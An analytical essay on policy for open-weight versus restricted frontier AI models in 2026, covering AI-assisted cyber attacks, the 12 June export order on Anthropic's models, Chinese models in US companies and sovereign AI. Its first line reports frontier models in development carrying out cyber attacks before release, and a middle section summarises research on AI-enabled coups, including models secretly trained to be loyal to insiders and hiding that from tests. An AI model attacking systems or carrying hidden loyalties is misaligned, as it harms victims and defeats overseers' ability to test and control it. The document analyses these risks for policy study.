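The attack on Hugging Face was part of a recent run of cyber attacks by frontier models still in development, which *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) described in August. Restricting public access would not have prevented these attacks, because the models carried them out before release.

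The table probably understates how often attackers use open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can search its records for suspicious requests and connect them to an account. When a criminal runs GLM-5.3 privately, investigators may find traces on the victim's computers but have no record of what the criminal asked. If attackers carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones, and investigators could identify the model in 20% of the closed cases and 2% of the open ones, the public record would show 20 attacks with closed models and 2 with open ones.

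Timing does not settle the question either. The October wave came about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but over the same period defenders were using closed models to find thousands of flaws, and attackers could also use public closed models. Investigators could learn more by recording which AI tools they find on seized computers, or by comparing attacks with the distinctive behavior of particular models.

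### Whether the world would have been fine

On 6 October, shortly before the wave, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought attacks would have clearly increased, but that this would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a sudden jump in danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of change. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then, as Blanco also noted.

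A quiet month is only weak evidence, since victims may take longer to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used. Defenders had also used Mythos Preview to repair flaws for almost five months before GLM-5.3 was released. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had the model before any of those repairs. Experience with GLM-5.3 is therefore better evidence about releasing a model after a period of restricted access than about releasing it immediately.

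Lambert was reacting to predictions he considered exaggerated. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more reasonable. Even before the release of GLM-5.3, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Lambert's site Interconnects, had treated cyber attacks as a more tangible danger than biological weapons, the subject of earlier worries about open models.

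By 30 October, Lambert still largely agreed with his earlier claim, but he was nervous about it and noted that he is not a cyber security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He thought the trouble so far had mostly affected people who run large digital products, but accepted that this could change.

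The two sides had not agreed on what would count as a disaster. Lambert called his opponents' prediction falsifiable, but a forecast of substantial harm is hard to test without a number and a date. He admits he should have said what "fine" meant. Useful measures would include money lost to attacks in a year, days when hospitals had to turn patients away, and hours without power or water. Researchers would also need to estimate how much of any change in these measures came from open weights.

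Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society does not have to prevent hacking with open models in advance. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, and governments and companies could respond even after open models had caused billions of dollars of extra damage. This argument is persuasive for theft and fraud, but weaker for an attack that cuts off a city's water or shuts down several hospitals at once, because people could die before anyone responded.

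Lawfare advises governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This advice supports spending on cyber defence whatever governments decide about open weights.

### Which defenders gain

The conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe describe help to show how the same open-weight model can have different effects on different defenders.

| Defender | Ability to find its own flaws | How repairs reach the people at risk | Likely effect of wide access |
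|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a major web browser | High | Automatic updates every week | Gains if updates arrive before attackers can exploit the repairs |
| Volunteer open-source project | Higher than before, but short of people to check reports | Often through other companies' products | Mixed, because discoveries can outpace repairs |
| Hospital or water company with old equipment | Low | By hand, and sometimes never | Probably loses until somebody replaces or isolates the equipment |
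| Employees who receive fake calls and messages | No software flaw to find | Training and new ways to check identities | Probably loses at first |

These are judgements from the evidence above, and nobody has measured the overall effect for any of the four groups. The first group protects the most people with each repair, so its gains could outweigh many smaller losses. For example, Z.ai says its models found flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, where each repair can protect a very large number of computers.

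A hospital could hire a security firm to search its network for flaws with an open-weight model, but the firm's report would help only if the hospital could afford the repairs. An attacker can use one exploit against a thousand hospitals with the same old software, while each hospital has to pay for its own repair or replacement. Wide access to a model makes it easier for both attackers and hospitals to find flaws, but it does much less to lower a hospital's cost of replacing a scanner or pump.

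## Who controls advanced AI when access is narrow or wide

Anthropic and OpenAI gained a kind of control that matters beyond security when they chose which defenders could use their best security models. As models take over work in offices, laboratories and armies, whoever controls the strongest ones gains influence over everyone who relies on them. Advocates of open release often consider this influence as dangerous as misuse. Some researchers share the concern but would still keep the most powerful models from the public.

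### How a small group could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use AI to seize power illegally. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, and think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

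Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could make such a workforce loyal to one person rather than to the law.

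A few employees of an AI company could also secretly train a model to be loyal to them while it appeared to serve its users. Ministries and armed forces might install the model before anyone noticed. Ordinary tests could miss the loyalty if the model acted on it only in rare circumstances.

The third danger is exclusive access. One developer might get far ahead of the others, or a few insiders might control a developer's strongest model while the public, the government and most of their colleagues have never used it. With enough chips, those insiders could run as many copies of it as a large ministry has staff.

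Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how rulers have kept power in the past and on what AI may soon be able to do. Its strongest part is the claim that plotters would no longer need people who can refuse orders, because this depends only on AI doing those people's jobs reliably. The claim about exclusive access also depends on a lead large and long enough to overpower everyone else. If rivals were only months behind, plotters would have to act quickly or hide how capable their model was.

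### Sharing a model without publishing it

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties without releasing them openly, so that criminals still wouldn't have them. For example, a legislature, an independent auditor, the armed forces and a rival company could each have a model as good as the developer's best. If the developer's chief executive tried to break into government systems, the others could use equally good models to detect and resist the attempt.

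Suppose five parties each hold a copy of an advanced AI system, and each has a 10% chance of supporting a leader who tries to seize power. If they decide independently, the chance that all five support the leader is one in 100,000. But if the leader can dismiss the people in charge of four of them, those four effectively make one decision, and the chance rises to one in 100. A government would therefore need to examine closely who appoints and pays each party.

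Sharing also increases the risk of theft. If each of the five holders has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. The developer could avoid extra copies by giving the parties access through its own interface, but it could then cut them off when their restraint was most needed. A party meant to restrain the developer needs its own copy, or a legal right to access that the developer cannot suspend.

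The table compares this approach with the alternatives. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested any of them.

| Danger | Only the developer has the model | Several parties share it | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workforce loyal to one leader | The developer, or a government that controls it, decides whom the systems obey | The parties can insist on common rules | Any leader with enough chips can train a loyal copy |
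| A secret loyalty | Few people can look for it | Several teams can look for it independently | Anyone can look, but may not find it |
| Exclusive access | A few people have a capability that nobody can match | Others have the same capability | Others have the published model, but not an unreleased one |

### What open weights leave unequal

Open weights protect users from a sudden cut-off and let a company move a model from one hosting firm to another, and competition between hosts keeps the price down. This weakens the developer's power over its customers but does much less to restrain someone who wants to use AI to dominate others.

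Organisations with the same model can run very different numbers of copies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and processing text takes additional memory. An organisation with 200 of these chips could therefore run at most ten copies, while one with 200,000 could run at most 10,000. By publishing the weights, Moonshot gave both organisations a model of the same quality, but the larger one can still get a thousand times as much work from it.

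The largest developers can also keep their next model to themselves. If a developer's staff use a model for three months before its release, and open-weight models match it four months after release, outsiders are seven months behind the staff. If the developer stops releasing its best models, outsiders may not know how far behind they are. The performance effect also widens the gap, because the biggest spenders use any improvement in efficiency to move further ahead.

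An older model can still help people resist. A journalist could use one to search a government's accounts for hidden payments, and a utility could use one to find known weaknesses in its network. In a direct contest between two hackers, however, the one with the better model and more copies of it has the advantage.

Open weights may even help some people who are plotting to seize power. A developer that hosts its own model can notice that a general is training a version that obeys only him, or refuse to let him do it. A general who has downloaded the weights can train that version without anyone's permission. Wide access may therefore make it harder for one company to dominate the world but easier for a ruler to dominate one country. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect.

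### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people who favour restriction think it helps to have only a few frontier developers, because a government then knows whom to inspect and the companies can agree on precautions more easily. Suppose an agreement works only if every developer keeps it, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers and 36% with twenty. If every developer also checks on every other, there are 3 pairs of developers checking on each other in a group of three and 190 in a group of twenty.

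A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months on safety tests and still release first. One that is two weeks ahead loses its lead if it spends a month testing, so it has a strong reason to hurry.

Those same six months also give the leading developer exclusive access. Outsiders might struggle to tell whether it wants the lead for testing or for gaining power. The developer needs supervision, most obviously from a government, but Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of Davidson and colleagues' work, lists heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage such a coup. Having only a few developers is safer only if several independent institutions can inspect them.

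Events in 2026 do not show that developers with a lead reliably use it to be cautious. Anthropic held back models of the Mythos class for only nine weeks. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the US government tried and failed to get the company to pause the release of its latest models. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, so the two sides disagreed about how much caution was enough. A developer can also be cautious without a lead, as Z.ai was when it delayed GLM-5.3.

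### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could get past Mythos's safeguards. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

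Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

Anthropic disputed the government's reasons in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the method it had seen as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set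 out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such export controls. It was also an abrupt change of approach. Earlier that month, the administration had issued an executive order that made pre-release testing of the most advanced models voluntary, specifically to avoid a licensing system.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* dates the release to 13 June, the day after, though other accounts give 16 June. Either way, Z.ai must have trained the model before Lutnick wrote his letter, so the order did not cause the release, but it did give Z.ai an unusually good moment to promise openness.

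The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter described by Fortune (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that these partners were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after access ended. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, deal with them before they caused harm, and work with the government on standards for assessing models.

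### What each side concluded

Supporters of open weights took the order as proof that customers of a closed model can lose it overnight. R Street argues that Americans are ceding ground to China because they fear open-source AI. It says GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That comparison depends heavily on the test, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed.

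GLM-5.2 was probably not the best replacement for Fable 5 at the time, because Opus 4.8 was still available and even Z.ai rated it above GLM-5.2 for coding. But no government could take GLM-5.2 back from people who had downloaded it, and a customer who valued that more than performance had a good reason to switch.

Supporters of restriction can point to the same events. The government suspected a danger, and within hours nobody could use the models. Less than three weeks later it had obtained security commitments and restored access. If the government had found a serious flaw in the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a letter to Z.ai would not have affected the copies already on other people's computers.

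After its dispute with the government, Anthropic's position on open weights was between no restrictions and a ban. Following the open letter in July, it said it had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. This position depends on somebody deciding which capabilities are dangerous, and the June order showed how badly a company and a government can disagree about that.

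The episode also showed that a government can have more power over a frontier developer than the developer has over its customers. This might reassure people who mainly fear AI companies, but not those who fear heads of state. The administration showed little sign of wanting the models for itself, since Axios notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. Even so, a less scrupulous government could use the same procedure to deny a model to its opponents. Requiring written reasons, a time limit and a quick appeal to a court would make that harder while leaving the government able to stop a dangerous release.

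Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held five days after the order. It reports that the main reaction abroad was concern that the United States had a "kill switch" for other countries' AI, rather than alarm about what Fable 5 could do. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts said improvised decisions were damaging Washington's effort to sell American AI. This is a practical problem for advocates of non-proliferation, who need foreign governments to help enforce their restrictions.

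### American companies that run Chinese models

The American government also worries about depending on foreign AI. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the committees also examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

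Many companies had chosen the Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

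The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee compares the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, because people can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

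The committees' own evidence suggests that companies could replace Chinese models more easily than the comparison with telecoms equipment implies. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. That is a serious burden, but replacing telecoms equipment took years. The committees also acknowledge that a company sends much less data to China if it runs the weights on its own servers.

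Companies that want better models will depend on new versions, and the chairmen warn that the terms are changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Chinese developers are also losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing to stay in business, so their low prices may not last. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

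A model could also behave in ways its users do not want and ordinary tests do not reveal. This resembles the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe, though the published findings concern a possible risk rather than a proven case. The chairmen want organisations to know which models they are running, which would help wherever the models come from. They also recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives.

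Some of the report's examples support these measures less well. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen call this an early warning. But an attacker can download such a model whether or not Airbnb uses one, so persuading American companies to switch would not prevent such an attack.

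Both governments have an interest in the argument. Before the report appeared, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is still reasonable, because the chairmen themselves found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility.

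### When the supplier of open models changes its mind

China's draft export controls reminded users of Chinese models in October that free access can end. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security read the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. But in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was not stopping the flow of open models, only making clear that it could.

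According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Chinese officials and AI companies discussed options in their July talks that ranged up to barring public release of the most advanced models.

Such a ban would affect open-weight users gradually. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier when the releases stop, its users will be sixteen months behind a year later. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access to it in one evening. The table compares the kinds of dependence.

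| Source of the AI | What others can withdraw | When the user feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed foreign model, used through an interface | The model itself | The same day |
| Foreign open-weight model, run at home | New versions and support | Gradually, as the model falls behind |
| National model built on foreign open weights | The next base model | At the next major upgrade |
| National model trained from scratch | Foreign chips | When the country needs more computing power |

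Companies can also withhold a model's weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark, although many countries had built their national models on Meta's earlier open weights.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model. Many of their governments now pay for "sovereign AI", meaning computing centres, models or data that the country itself controls. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Forty percent of these countries have only one project.

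Most governments cannot train a competitive model from scratch, so they usually start from an open-weight model when building a national one. Most projects that disclose a base model have adapted a foreign open-weight one. American models make up three-fifths of these foreign bases, and Meta's Llama is still the most common. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in national projects in six countries.

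Worry about being cut off has led more governments to train their own models, which now make up about 40% of the model projects. These models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, making them at least 40 times smaller than Kimi K3. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

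Running models on domestic servers protects governments from foreign requests for their data as well as from a sudden cut-off. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data. Chatham House reports that this is pushing medium-sized powers towards domestic computing and open-source models.

A country that pursues sovereign AI still depends on others. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new sovereign AI projects were for infrastructure such as data centres, which usually depend on imported chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* points out that even the United States relies on foreign factories and equipment. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it only exchanges one dependency for another.

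Lawfare compares China's offer of free weights with its subsidised telecoms equipment of twenty years ago. Ethiopia took years to regain a strong position over its network, and did so only by bringing in a second supplier, also Chinese. Open weights leave a country freer because it can run them on any suitable chips. The comparison is closer if a government also buys its data centre, cloud service and maintenance from China.

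How much this matters depends partly on whether open-weight models keep up. If they stay good enough for most work, a country can choose among several suppliers and needs frontier models only for a few tasks. If the leading companies pull far ahead, countries without access may fall behind in their economies and defences, and the United States would gain great influence over them. The Stanford memo treats this as a central uncertainty. It also describes a possible "third stack", in which medium-sized powers would combine open models, varied hardware and joint purchasing. They would have to agree on common standards, and the United States might offer individual countries better terms to stay out.

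The United States could also guarantee its partners access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. This resembles the sharing that Davidson and colleagues propose, with countries in place of institutions. According to the memo, however, many governments do not trust American promises, some have nothing to offer in return, and few consider catastrophic misuse urgent compared with jobs and economic dependence. More governments could come to see misuse as urgent if widely available models start to damage infrastructure across borders.

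CNAS urges the US government to make access more predictable. Long notice would be a good start, because DoorDash needed six months to replace one embedded model, while users of Fable 5 had no warning.
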